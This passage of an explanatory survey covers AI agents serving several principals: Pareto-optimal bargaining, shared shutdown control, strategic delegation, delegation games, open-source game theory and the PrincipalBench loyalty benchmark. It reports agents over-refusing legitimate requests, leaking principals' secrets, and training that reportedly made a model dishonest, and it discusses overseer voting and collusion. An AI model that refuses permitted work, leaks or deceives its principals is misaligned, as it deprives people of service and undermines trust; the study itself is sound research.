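It is hard to measure how much of the racing between labs is due to the contest for a prize. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three competing labs complete an AI "takeoff", a period of very rapid progress, in 18 months. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, it would take 69 months. Removing the contest for the prize, before any other cause of haste, closes more than 90% of the gap in the probability of catastrophe between these two cases. This would strongly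 support Objective 7.2, but the model attributes to the contest any speed not explained by impatience or the labs' disregard for risks to others, so the result depends on how fast the labs would really race.

### Weights that follow the evidence

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) worked out what Pareto-optimal plans for a shared agent have in common when its principals disagree about probabilities. The principals agree on a plan before the agent starts work. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan would be better for one principal, by that principal's own estimate, without being worse for another by theirs. Harsanyi's fixed weights produce such plans when the principals agree on the probabilities.

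In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. An even split gives each of them 20. Suppose instead that the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan.

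A robot with fixed weights can't carry out a plan that depends on the cake's colour, because the colour doesn't change how much anyone enjoys the cake. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake. Above 2/3 Alice always gets the whole cake, and below 1/3 Bob always gets it all.

Critch and Russell proved that a plan for two principals is Pareto-optimal only if, at every step, the agent chooses the action that maximizes

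*w*₁ × P₁(*o* | *a*) × E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂ × P₂(*o* | *a*) × E₂[*U*₂]

for some pair of starting weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. Here *o* is everything the agent has observed so far and *a* is what it has done. P₁(*o* | *a*) is the probability that principal 1 gave to those observations in advance, assuming those actions. E₁[*U*₁] is the utility that principal 1 would now expect from the next action, judged by principal 1's own beliefs. The terms for principal 2 work the same way.

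Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. If the cake is red, the system multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, then rescales the weights to add up to 1, which gives 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3, so the system gives it to Alice. If the principals had the same beliefs, they would assign equal probabilities, the weights would never change, and the formula would reduce to Harsanyi's.

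The proof relies on the agent being able to choose at random between plans. This makes the set of expected utilities that the principals can reach convex, so every Pareto-optimal plan maximizes some weighted sum of them. An agent would maximize the same sum if a hidden coin toss had decided at the outset whose picture of the world was true and whose wishes counted. As evidence comes in, the agent revises its estimate of how the coin fell. A principal whose predictions come true therefore gains influence over the agent's aims as well as its forecasts.

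Small differences in foresight can give one principal nearly complete control. If one principal gives each of ten independent events a 60% chance, the other gives each a 40% chance, and all ten happen, the ratio of the first principal's weight to the second's grows by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

Both principals expect to gain from the bet, but they can't both be right. Splitting the cake produces a total utility of 40, and giving it all to one person produces 30. If the colours are equally likely, Alice and Bob each get 15 on average from the bet, instead of the 20 they would get from splitting the cake. A bet is easier to justify in the race, where two equally strong teams would actually get 0.35 each from racing and 0.5 each from a project with contingent control. The teams find the bet attractive because they are overconfident, and by signing it they avoid the accident risk.

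Critch and Russell hope such plans will persuade people to share systems they would otherwise buy or build separately. Their examples include a single office assistant for a whole team and a security system that several companies or countries run together. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) reaches the related conclusion that when objectives differ in how they weigh the present against the future, the combined reward has to depend on past events as well as the current situation.

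### Negotiable reinforcement learning

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) turned the theorem into a program. The program treats the coin as an unknown fact about the world, which reduces the two-principal problem to a standard planning problem with hidden information. Existing algorithms can then look for an approximate solution.

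The researchers tested the program on a small grid representing a frozen lake. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach one goal and believed that every move would work as intended. Principal 2 preferred a different goal and believed that the ice made 20% of moves fail. When every move worked, the agent first headed for principal 2's goal, then turned towards principal 1's after eight successes in a row. Principal 2 had given that run a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the ratio of the weights had shifted about sixfold in principal 1's favour. When the researchers made the ice slippery, the first move failed. Principal 1 had considered that impossible, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover. With this method, a principal that claims to be certain risks losing all influence after a single event it had ruled out.

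Desai and colleagues also estimated how each losing principal would view the agent's prospects along the way. Principal 2 remained hopeful until the agent turned, then expected much less. Principal 1 lost all hope at the first slip. A principal in that position may want to stop cooperating, and Critch and Russell accept that their plans work only if principals keep to them after losing the bet.

The race shows why that is a problem. If the winner of the test gets 75% of the control, the loser keeps 25%. If the loser can leave and start a new race with the same accident risk, it gains by leaving when it thinks its chance of winning that race is above 0.25/0.7, or 36%. If the winner gets only 62%, the loser leaves only if it puts its chance above 54%, and both teams would still have signed at the start. The Pareto-optimal plan with equal starting weights gives the winner everything, because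 each team expects 0.8 from it. This plan is the most attractive to sign, but it is also the easiest to regret because the loser has nothing to lose by leaving.

Referees for the NIPS 2018 conference, which published the paper along with their reports, raised other doubts. One thought that people often prefer a fair plan to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else, and that principals may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough. Another objected that the program is not really reinforcement learning, because it calculates from models supplied in advance instead of learning from rewards.

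The cake example also shows that principals can gain by lying about their beliefs, although the same referee suggested they would have no reason to, since accurate predictions earn them influence. Suppose Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red but says 50%, while Bob is honest and the starting weights are equal. If the cake is red, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is 0.5 to 0.1, and Alice still gets all of it. If it is green, the ratio is 0.5 to 0.9, which gives Alice a weight of 0.36, just enough for an even split. She therefore expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, compared with 27 if she is honest.

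Critch had listed honest reporting among the unsolved problems in 2017. A party might also exaggerate how well it could do alone to get a higher starting weight. The theorem doesn't help to choose those weights, and even a plan that serves only Alice is Pareto-optimal. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that each party does better than it would by walking away. Finally, it assumes that the principals know one another's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, she may want to trade some control for it, but the theorem doesn't cover such a trade.

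### Shared control and shutdown

An agreement about future weights offers little protection if one party can take over the machine. The simplest safeguard under Critch and Krueger's direction 25, *shareable execution control*, is a computer that starts only after several people have entered their passwords. *Secure multi-party computation* uses cryptography to let several parties compute on their combined data without showing it to one another. Parties who don't want to rely entirely on software could each keep a physical part of the system. Two institutions that distrust each other could also swap rights, so that each controls some of the other's uses of a new technology.

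A hypothetical example shows the trade-off between requiring all parties to agree before a system is shut down and letting any one party shut it down. Suppose five parties review a system independently, and each notices a real fault 90% of the time and raises a false alarm about a sound system 5% of the time.

| Votes needed for shutdown | Chance of stopping a faulty system | Chance of stopping a sound system |
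|---|---|---|
| One | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| Three | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| Five | 59.0% | Less than one in a million |

Requiring three votes seems a sensible compromise for an ordinary service. But if a single missed fault could kill everyone, a miss rate of 0.9% is far too high, and it may be worth accepting frequent false alarms. The system may then stop so often that it isn't worth sharing, and the partners go back to building their own.

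A party may also use its shutdown right as a threat. Once a society relies on a system to distribute food, for example, anyone who can switch it off can demand concessions. Critch and Krueger would give such rights only to secure and trustworthy institutions and make the rights revocable if abused. Revoking them requires an authority that rival states may not accept.

### Collusion and weaker oversight

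Objective 7.3 relies on the fact that an accident harms everyone in the partnership. If one government would accept some danger to the public for the sake of a political goal, a partner that doesn't share the goal has reason to object. But Critch and Krueger warn that adding overseers can also diffuse responsibility, if each relies on the others to deal with a danger they all know about. For example, if one careful inspector misses 10% of faults, two who relax and each miss 40% will together miss 16%, even if their mistakes are independent.

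The reviewers' mistakes may not be independent. In *groupthink*, members of a group adjust their beliefs to fit its consensus. Contact with a rival institution can correct one laboratory's groupthink, but the partners may also start to see themselves as one large group. If the five reviewers in the table always reached the same verdict, they would miss 10% of faults under every voting rule.

*Collusion* is a danger to people outside the partnership. Companies that share control of a powerful system can also use it to raise prices or keep out competitors, which antitrust law exists to prevent. Critch and Krueger expect that sharing control while respecting the letter and spirit of that law will be hard. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that people inside leading AI companies worry that even cooperation on safety could attract antitrust scrutiny,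 and it recommends that governments create specific ways for the companies to coordinate. OpenAI has promised in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Keeping this promise could end a race, but it would also concentrate power in one project. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of policy papers, includes a proposal for an "AI cartel" and describes competition versus collusion as a strategic dilemma.

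### Why newcomers matter

The calculation for two teams assumed that nobody else could enter the race. Suppose they share a system, but a third team then races against them and the 30% accident risk returns. Even if the partners have a two-thirds chance of winning together, each expects 0.7 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.23. Each would expect the same in a three-way race, so they gain nothing by sharing.

The teams could invite the newcomer to join, but agreement gets harder as the number of teams grows. With two teams, a team refuses an equal share only if it puts its chance of winning above 71%, when the average chance is 50%. With ten teams, it refuses if it puts its chance above 14%, when the average is 10%, so a little overconfidence is enough to keep a team out. Contingent control helps with known rivals, but nobody can write terms for a company that doesn't exist yet. The approach therefore suits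 a race between a few identifiable developers who can keep others out. It is much less suited to competition between thousands of firms that can all buy similar software, as in the production web.

Keeping others from developing competing systems usually takes a government. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists options for reducing races between companies, such as limiting how many may operate, allocating computing power centrally, and sharing profits so that the winner doesn't take everything. For states, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a single global development project and assumes that everyone outside it would remain under restrictions. Such a project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination and could become more powerful than any one member state. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares the obstacles to such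 proposals with those that have long hindered international control of atomic energy. It presents joint safety research as more promising, because no state benefits if a rival loses control of its AI. Such research also doesn't require anyone to give up a separate system.

Developers may prefer to keep their systems separate. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, compared building one joint system with building separate systems designed to avoid damaging conflict between them. He thought the joint system seemed better for the world, but found at least weak reasons for developers to choose separate ones.

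## Why loyal agents can leave their principals worse off

Loyalty helps a lot when all the AI agents in a team work for one principal. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) examines teams in which a supervising agent hands subtasks to specialized ones. The specialists know things the supervisor doesn't, but this causes no trouble if they report truthfully and their incentives fully match the supervisor's.

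Agents can all be loyal to rival principals and still serve them badly. In the contract-review game, both firms' systems obey their owners perfectly, yet each owner earns 2 when both could have earned 3. Competition can even give an owner a reason to use an agent whose goal differs from the owner's own, which economists call *strategic delegation*. John Vickers analysed it in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out which instructions competing owners would settle on.

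### Telling an agent to sell too much

In Fershtman and Judd's model, each firm's owner cares only about profit but hires a manager to decide how much to produce. The manager's pay depends on a mix of profit and sales revenue. The owners choose these mixes simultaneously, and the managers then compete, knowing one another's pay schemes.

Suppose that firms A and B make the same product at a cost of 10 per unit, and that the price is 20 minus their total output. If each firm's agent maximizes that firm's profit, each firm produces 3.3 units and earns 11.1.

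A's owner can do better with a more aggressive agent. When A produces *q* units, B's profit-maximizing agent responds by producing (10 − *q*)/2, so A earns *q*(10 − *q*)/2, which is highest when *q* is 5. The owner can get the agent to produce 5 units by giving profit a weight of 75% and revenue a weight of 25%, which has the same effect as telling it that a unit costs only 7.5. B's agent then cuts its output to 2.5 units, so A earns 12.5 and B earns 6.25.

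B's owner has the same opportunity. When each owner chooses the best reply to the other's instructions, both give profit a weight of 80%, and each firm produces 4 units and earns 8. If only A's owner went back to plain profit maximization, A's profit would fall from 8 to 7.1, and the same is true for B.

| Instructions | Output of A and B | Price | Profit of A and B | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
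| Both maximize profit | 3.3 and 3.3 | 13.3 | 11.1 and 11.1 | 22.2 |
| Only A is aggressive | 5 and 2.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 and 6.25 | 28.1 |
| Both are aggressive | 4 and 4 | 12 | 8 and 8 | 32 |
| Both restrict output by agreement | 2.5 and 2.5 | 15 | 12.5 and 12.5 | 12.5 |

The agents follow their instructions exactly in every row. The owners lose money because each has a good reason to give instructions that hurt the other.

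An agent's aggression helps its owner only if the rival agent knows about it and backs down. If B's agent expects A's to produce the usual 3.3 units, it will produce 3.3 itself. An aggressive agent that produces 5 units would then earn A only 8.3, less than the 11.1 A would earn if its agent also produced 3.3. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know one another's contracts, arguing that firms rarely change them, so rivals eventually learn the terms. But a company can rewrite an AI agent's instructions in seconds, so rivals have less reason to believe the instructions the company announces. Techniques that let agents prove what they will do could restore the advantage of aggression, but they could also make agreements to produce less more credible.

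Fershtman and Judd exclude contracts that tell an agent to care about the other firm's profits, partly because they might be illegal as a means of collusion. They add that allowing such contracts wouldn't solve the problem, because each owner wants the *other* firm's agent to be cooperative.

Evidence that real owners behave this way is mixed at best. *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) tested a model of this kind on executive pay and did not confirm its predictions. The effects of sales and profits on pay varied significantly between firms and industries. One guess is that changing how human managers behave may be too costly or slow for owners to use them this way, in which case AI agents would suit the theory better.

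### Who gains when the owners lose

The buyers' gain in the table is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they do pay. It rises from 22.2 to 32 when both owners choose aggressive instructions. This increase is larger than the owners' loss, so the combined gain of owners and buyers rises from 44.4 to 48. The coordination failure between the owners therefore benefits everyone else in this market.

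Production also shifts towards the more efficient firm. If B's unit cost is 11 instead of 10, A makes 58% of the output when both agents maximize profit and 63% when both owners choose their best instructions.

Cooperation between the owners has the opposite effect. If they agree to produce 2.5 units each, both earn 12.5, but the buyers' gain falls to 12.5 and the combined gain to 37.5. Research that helps agents of rival principals cooperate could also help them restrict output in this way.

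Delegation can also produce a milder form of collusion without any agreement. Fershtman and Judd find that when firms sell different products and compete by setting prices, each owner wants an agent that charges more, because the rival's agent will raise its price as well. Suppose each firm's sales equal 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, and each unit costs 3. Profit-maximizing agents would charge 6, and each firm would earn 18. With the owners' best instructions, which penalize sales, the agents charge about 6.27 and each firm earns about 18.7. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also found that delegation makes quantity competition more like perfect competition and price competition more like collusion.

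Production can also harm people who neither own the firms nor buy from them, and low prices don't help these people. Suppose each unit produced causes them 5 units of harm. After subtracting this harm, the total gain is 8 when both agents are aggressive, 11.1 when both maximize profit, and 12.5 when the owners restrict output. This reverses the earlier ranking, and the cartel is now the best of the three for society as a whole. The production web fits this case in its middle years, when goods are cheap and plentiful but production uses up land and water. Whether cooperation between principals is desirable therefore depends on what they produce and whom it harms, which can't be determined from the principals' own payoffs.

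### Measuring loyalty and cooperation separately

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) offers a general theory of agents that act for different principals. Each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. A *delegation game* lists, for every combination of actions, each agent's payoff by its own standards and each principal's payoff. The paper describes such a game with four measures, each ranging from 0 to 1.

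- **Individual alignment** compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
- **Individual capability** is the share of the attainable payoff that an agent secures, given what the others do. An agent that could get anything from 0 to 10 and gets 8 scores 0.8.
- **Collective alignment** measures how similar the agents' preferences are to one another. It is 1 only if all the agents want the same thing.
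- **Collective capability** measures how far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the best possible average payoff, whether by communication, promises, norms or some other means.

In the contract-review game, loyal and competent agents score 1 on both individual measures, but their collective alignment is only about 0.05 under the distance formula from the researchers' experiments. Collective capability is 0 for agents that always drop human review and 1 for agents that always keep it.

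Sourbut and colleagues prove that any of these measures can take any value while the other three stay the same. Making an agent more obedient therefore does not necessarily make it better at working with other people's agents.

They also prove that loyalty can coexist with almost total failure. Their proof uses a game like the contract-review game but with more extreme payoffs, such as 0.99 each if both agents cooperate, 0.01 each if neither does, and 1 for the defector and 0 for the other if only one defects. Loyal agents both defect, so each principal gets 0.98 less than if both had cooperated, on a scale from 0 to 1. Other payoffs can bring this loss arbitrarily close to 1.

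Having similar preferences doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. The proof uses the Traveller's Dilemma, in which an airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner to claim between $2 and $100. In the classic version, both receive the lower of the two claims, but if the claims differ, the lower claimant gets $2 more and the higher claimant $2 less. The owners' payments never differ by more than $4, so they have nearly the same interests. But each agent gains by claiming $1 less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to claim $2. As the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment approaches 1 and the loss approaches the full range.

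If the agents score 1 on every measure except collective alignment, they reach an outcome that can't be improved for one principal without hurting another, but it may not have the highest total benefit. Suppose Ana gains 3 from a Monday meeting and Ben gains 5 from a Tuesday one. Ana's agent ranks the days as she does but records her gain as 6, while Ben's agent records his correctly. Agents that maximize the sum of their own scores will choose Monday, by 6 to 5, although Tuesday gives the principals more in total. Assigning each person a separate loyal agent therefore doesn't remove the problem of comparing utilities.

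Their main theorem puts an upper limit on how much average benefit the principals lose. The limit is a sum of terms for disloyalty, individual mistakes, failure to cooperate, and mismatched scales of this kind. For perfectly loyal and competent agents whose scales match their principals', it reduces to

average loss ≤ (1 − *C*) × (*w*\* − *w*₀),

where *C* is collective capability, *w*\* is the best possible average payoff and *w*₀ is the average payoff in the worst equilibrium. In the contract-review game the second bracket is 3 − 2 = 1. The loss is therefore at most 1 if the agents can't cooperate at all, and at most 0.5 if *C* is 0.5.

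Small individual mistakes can also do more damage when agents interact than when one acts alone. The researchers construct a game whose only equilibrium gives everybody their best outcome. Slightly imperfect agents can still end up with almost the worst outcome, with each responding almost optimally to the other's error.

The experiments used randomly generated games, the simplest with about ten outcomes, and varied one measure at a time while holding the other three at 0.9. The principals' average benefit rose with each measure. In these small games, where coordination is easy, alignment mattered more than capability. The relationships held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, but the theoretical limits became looser. The experiments used no AI models, so the results illustrate the theory but don't show how real agents score.

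Measuring real agents would be difficult. Sourbut and colleagues could estimate alignment fairly easily from samples of play but found capability much harder to estimate, because an observer may never see the outcomes that better agents would have reached. Their method also requires watching the agents act both alone and together.

Sourbut and colleagues do not focus on how principals respond to one another's choice of agents, so their theory leaves out the strategic choice that Fershtman and Judd study. In the two-firm example, A's owner earns more with an agent that values sales, although this lowers the agent's individual alignment. The agent is still intent-aligned, because its owner wants it to value sales. Individual alignment compares the agent's objective with the owner's ultimate goal, and a strategic owner may want the two to differ.

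The theorem also covers only principals. If the two firms' profit-maximizing agents learned to restrict output together, their collective capability would rise, but buyers would lose more than the owners gained.

### When no set of instructions is stable

In the two-firm example, the owners settle on instructions that neither wants to change, partly because Fershtman and Judd consider only simple mixtures of profit and revenue. They note that an equilibrium may not exist if owners can write any contract, citing a 1982 result by Roger Myerson.

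Roberson (2026), in *Interacting Principal-Agent Games*, explains Myerson's example. Add a business story, and it involves two firms, each with an agent that privately learns whether product A or product B suits its market. The firm can launch the product that its agent recommends, or a safe product, C. It earns 6 from the right product, 0 from the wrong one and 5 from C. Each agent gets 1 if its firm launches the right product and 0 if it launches C. If the firm launches the wrong product, the agent gets either 1 or 2, depending on what the other firm does:

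- Firm 1's agent gets 2 if firm 2 launches A or B, and 1 if firm 2 launches C.
- Firm 2's agent gets 2 if firm 1 launches C, and 1 if firm 1 launches A or B.

Each firm wants to follow its agent's advice only if the agent has no reason to lie, and this makes the firms' choices cycle. If firm 2 always launches C, firm 1's agent gains nothing by lying, so firm 1 follows its advice. Firm 2's agent then has no incentive to lie, so firm 2 does the same. But now firm 1's agent gains by lying, so firm 1 switches to C. This gives firm 2's agent a reason to lie, so firm 2 also switches to C, and the cycle repeats.

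Mixing the options at random doesn't help. Even if firm 2 launches A or B only one time in a million, firm 1's agent strictly prefers to lie. A rule that works perfectly against one set of rival instructions can therefore fail if those instructions change even slightly.

Researchers have relaxed the definition of equilibrium in two ways. Myerson's *quasi-equilibrium* lets a principal pass up a profitable change of rules if a tiny move by a rival could make the new rules unworkable. Both firms can then stay with C. Roberson lets each agent expect to gain from lying, up to a small limit, and proves that under broad conditions an equilibrium exists however small the limit is. If the limit is 0.05 in Myerson's example, firm 1 follows its agent's advice half the time, firm 2 follows its own agent's advice 10% of the time, and both otherwise launch C. They earn 5.5 and 5.1 respectively. Roberson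 also proves that an exact equilibrium exists in one kind of contest between teams, and notes that Myerson's example has an exact equilibrium if a firm that changes its rules can't count on the agents responding as it would like.

Better alignment would help here, because a perfectly loyal agent would tell its firm the truth whatever the rival did. Both firms would then follow their agents' advice and earn 6. The instability comes from agents having interests of their own, so it is a single-system problem that appears only when several principals interact. Mostly loyal agents may not be enough, because honesty breaks down in this example as soon as lying is even slightly better for an agent.

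### Testing whether an agent stays on its principal's side

Existing AI agents are not perfectly loyal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* tests whether they protect their principal while talking to somebody with different interests. Its benchmark, PrincipalBench, has 75 tasks in which the principal gives the agent a job and some confidential information. A second language model then plays the other party, who may probe for secrets, flatter the agent or invent a deadline.

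For example, a seller asks $15,000 for a used car and tells the agent not to reveal that her minimum is $12,000 or that she is eager to sell. The agent can fail her by revealing the minimum, hinting that she is eager, giving in to an ultimatum, or including the private information in an advertisement it drafts for her. Other tasks test whether the agent protects third parties, such as witnesses to an incident. Some also check whether it carries out the principal's reasonable requests, because an agent that refused everything would never leak anything.

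The researchers ran 13 models on 36 of the tasks, with three versions of the instructions and five repetitions. A program searched the conversations for leaked facts, and language models judged whether the agent had failed its principal.

| Models | Conversations in which the agent failed |
|---|---|
| Nine models, including Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek-v3.1 | 5.5% to 19.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | 46.0% |
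| GPT-5-mini | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 | 71.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 75.3% |

The three worst models refused or ignored legitimate requests in 67% of conversations but leaked secrets in only 3%. The nine best leaked in 12% and over-refused in 14%. On 24 new tasks, the gap between the groups widened, and the better group's leak rate rose to 18%. Developers have since replaced several of these models, so the split between the groups matters more than the ranking of individual models. The researchers did not run the same models on comparable tasks without a second party, so the over-refusing models may be cautious in general.

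They also wrote seven rules for agents to follow, such as treating the other party as an unverified stranger and declining questions without naming what is secret. The rules cut Qwen3-32B's failures from 25% to 12% in a single run, but they made no reliable difference across the nine better models and made the three worst ones worse. The rules also led agents to mistake their own principal for the stranger and refuse their requests. Labeling each message with its sender reduced these refusals from 9 in 12 test conversations to 3.

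Finally, the researchers trained two small models to imitate larger ones that were following the rules. Training tended to reduce leaks but increase refusals, or the reverse, and the researchers conclude that this trade-off is a structural limit. Their own figures make the limit look less firm, because one model did better than the other on both measures. In single runs, the trained version of Llama-3.1-8B with the fewest failures leaked in 6% of conversations and over-refused in 14%, while the trained Qwen3-8B with the fewest leaks leaked in 8% and over-refused in 32%. The trained Qwen model's improvement disappeared almost entirely when a different language model judged the conversations. Independent replication would be especially valuable because one of the two authors works at Pine AI, which sells an agent of this kind, and a coding agent ran the experiments under the authors' direction.

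### Whether loyalty helps the group

PrincipalBench records whether the seller's agent served the seller, but not whether the buyer was treated fairly or whether the two missed a deal that both wanted. Suppose the seller would accept as little as 12,000 dollars and the buyer would pay up to 13,000, so a sale gives them a gain of 1,000 dollars to divide. If only the seller's agent keeps its limit secret, the seller gets more of that gain and the buyer gets less, but the total stays the same as long as they agree on a price.

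If both agents hold firm, they may not agree. The table uses invented figures, with the seller's expected gain in dollars first. It assumes that negotiations between two firm agents fail half the time.

| | Buyer's agent is open | Buyer's agent is firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's agent is open** | 500, 500 | 100, 900 |
| **Seller's agent is firm** | 900, 100 | 250, 250 |

As in the contract-review game, each principal wants a firm agent whatever the other chooses, so both choose one and end up with 250 instead of 500. Loyalty training that makes agents firmer would move people towards this worse outcome, yet an evaluation that scores one side at a time would show an improvement for both.

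The figures are based on the assumption that an agent that bargains firmly can't also be good at finding a deal. But a loyal agent could keep the seller's minimum secret and still suggest an early pickup date, which the buyer values more than she does. Experiments that measure both sides' results are needed to show how often real agents find such deals.

Loyalty also benefits the group. If two principals agree to be open, each needs an agent that will carry out the agreement and can't be talked out of it. An agent that gives in to any confident stranger is of little use for keeping promises and exposes its principal to fraud.

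It matters whether training teaches an agent to keep secrets or to lie. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* cites a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a document describing the model's tests and behaviour. Anthropic had trained the previous version, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, and found that this had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without that training, was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

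This is one developer's account of one change, and a different form of training might have produced tough negotiators that were also honest. But it suggests a problem that a principal may not notice when choosing an agent. A seller gains when her agent successfully bluffs one buyer, but if agents commonly bluff, buyers stop believing any of them, including those that tell the truth about what their principals would accept.

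## How agents of different principals could reach binding agreements

A buyer who suspects every agent of bluffing might still deal with one that could prove what it would do. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes two ways to get cooperation in a game played only once. An outsider can change the payoffs, as a fine does in the contract-review game, or the players can make binding conditional promises of the form "I will cooperate if you do". Such promises are hard for people to make because they cannot inspect a rival's intentions. Software is easier to inspect, copy and re-instruct, and it can negotiate at almost no cost, so researchers have proposed several ways for AI agents to reach agreements that people could not.

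### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before it acts. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by replacing their own. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls the wider field *open-source game theory*.

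The main example is the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the contract-review game. Each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns 0. Ordinary players both defect, just as both firms drop review.

Tennenholtz's solution is a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit it, each earns 2. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and so earns at most 1. But if one copy has an extra space, the two programs count as different and both defect. The players must therefore agree on the exact text beforehand, which is already a large part of the coordination they need.

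Critch and his co-authors study programs that search for mathematical proofs about each other. A *suspicious* program (DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") checks every possible proof up to *k* characters long. It cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. A *trusting* program (CUPOD) cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Against a program that always defects, a trusting program with a limit of *k* = 10 characters cooperates and gets nothing, because no proof is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

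The outcome is harder to predict when a program meets a copy of itself, since each has to predict a program that is predicting it. When *k* is large, two suspicious programs cooperate and two trusting ones defect. One might expect the reverse, because the search seems likely to go round in circles until it reaches the limit. Critch and colleagues put the suspicious case to a total of about 100 computer science students and faculty, and around 95% of them expected defection.

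| Programs, with a large *k* | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Two suspicious programs | Both cooperate |
| Two trusting programs | Both defect |
| Two programs that cooperate if they can prove "if I cooperate, so will the other" | Both cooperate |
| Two programs that defect if they can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect" | Both defect |
| A suspicious program and a trusting one | Unproven, but probably the suspicious one defects and the trusting one cooperates |

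A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 explains these outcomes. If a proof system can prove "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*. Let *S* be the statement that two suspicious programs cooperate with each other. If *S* had a short proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make *S* true. The proof system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove *S*, and the programs find that proof and cooperate. For two trusting programs, let *S* be the statement that both defect. A short proof of *S* would make both defect, so by the same argument such a proof exists. Löb's theorem sets no limit on the length of proofs, but Critch proved a version in 2019 that does.

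A suspicious program cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, so its owner can't be exploited. It defects against a program whose code is too tangled to analyse, even if that program would have cooperated, which gives developers a reason to write code that others can analyse. Mutual cooperation doesn't require certainty. If each program cooperates 95% of the time once it has proved that the other will do so at least 95% of the time, they both cooperate in at least 90% of games.

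These programs are a long way from practical use. The time needed to check possible proofs in alphabetical order grows exponentially with the length of the proofs. Critch and his co-authors suggest trying promising proofs first and think an ordinary computer could then run two suspicious programs, but they left this as an open problem. Today's AI agents are harder to analyse because they run on neural networks with billions of parameters, and nobody knows how to prove what such a network will do in a negotiation. Each player also needs assurance that the code it reads is the code its rival will run.

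Human institutions might use the idea without formal proofs. Two institutions could inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, then sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. If each has a policy of cooperating only once it knows the other will, the prediction comes true without an enforceable contract. Critch and his co-authors advise institutions to adopt this suspicious kind of policy before they reveal their inner workings to each other. Institutions with trusting policies may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection.

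Even perfect transparency doesn't determine which agreement the players reach. Tennenholtz showed that program equilibria can support a wide range of outcomes in which each player gets at least what they could guarantee alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player's program might always cooperate while the other's cooperates only 60% of the time. The first player then earns 1.2 and the second earns 2.4. Both prefer this to mutual defection, but they will disagree about who should get the larger payoff.

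### Making a clash less costly

Two agents that insist on different agreements may reach none. To limit the damage, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to agents' instructions that leave no principal worse off, however the agents would have played under their original instructions.

"Safe" means that we don't have to predict how the agents will play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If we could either let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give them $5 each, we couldn't say which is better for them without knowing how they would play.

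In an invented example of a safe improvement, two firms' agents claim the same patent, and each can insist or yield. If one insists and the other yields, the one that insists gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both yield, they share the patent and get 1 each. If both insist, a lawsuit costs each firm 5. The firms could agree to replace the lawsuit with quick arbitration that costs each of them 1. But if the agents know that it now costs less when both insist, they will insist more often. The table is calculated for the equilibrium in which both agents choose at random with the same probabilities.

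| If both agents insist | How often each insists | How often they clash | Average payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | 17% | 3% | 0.83 |
| Arbitration, and the agents know that it costs 1 | 50% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Arbitration, but the agents act as if it cost 5 | 17% | 3% | 0.94 |

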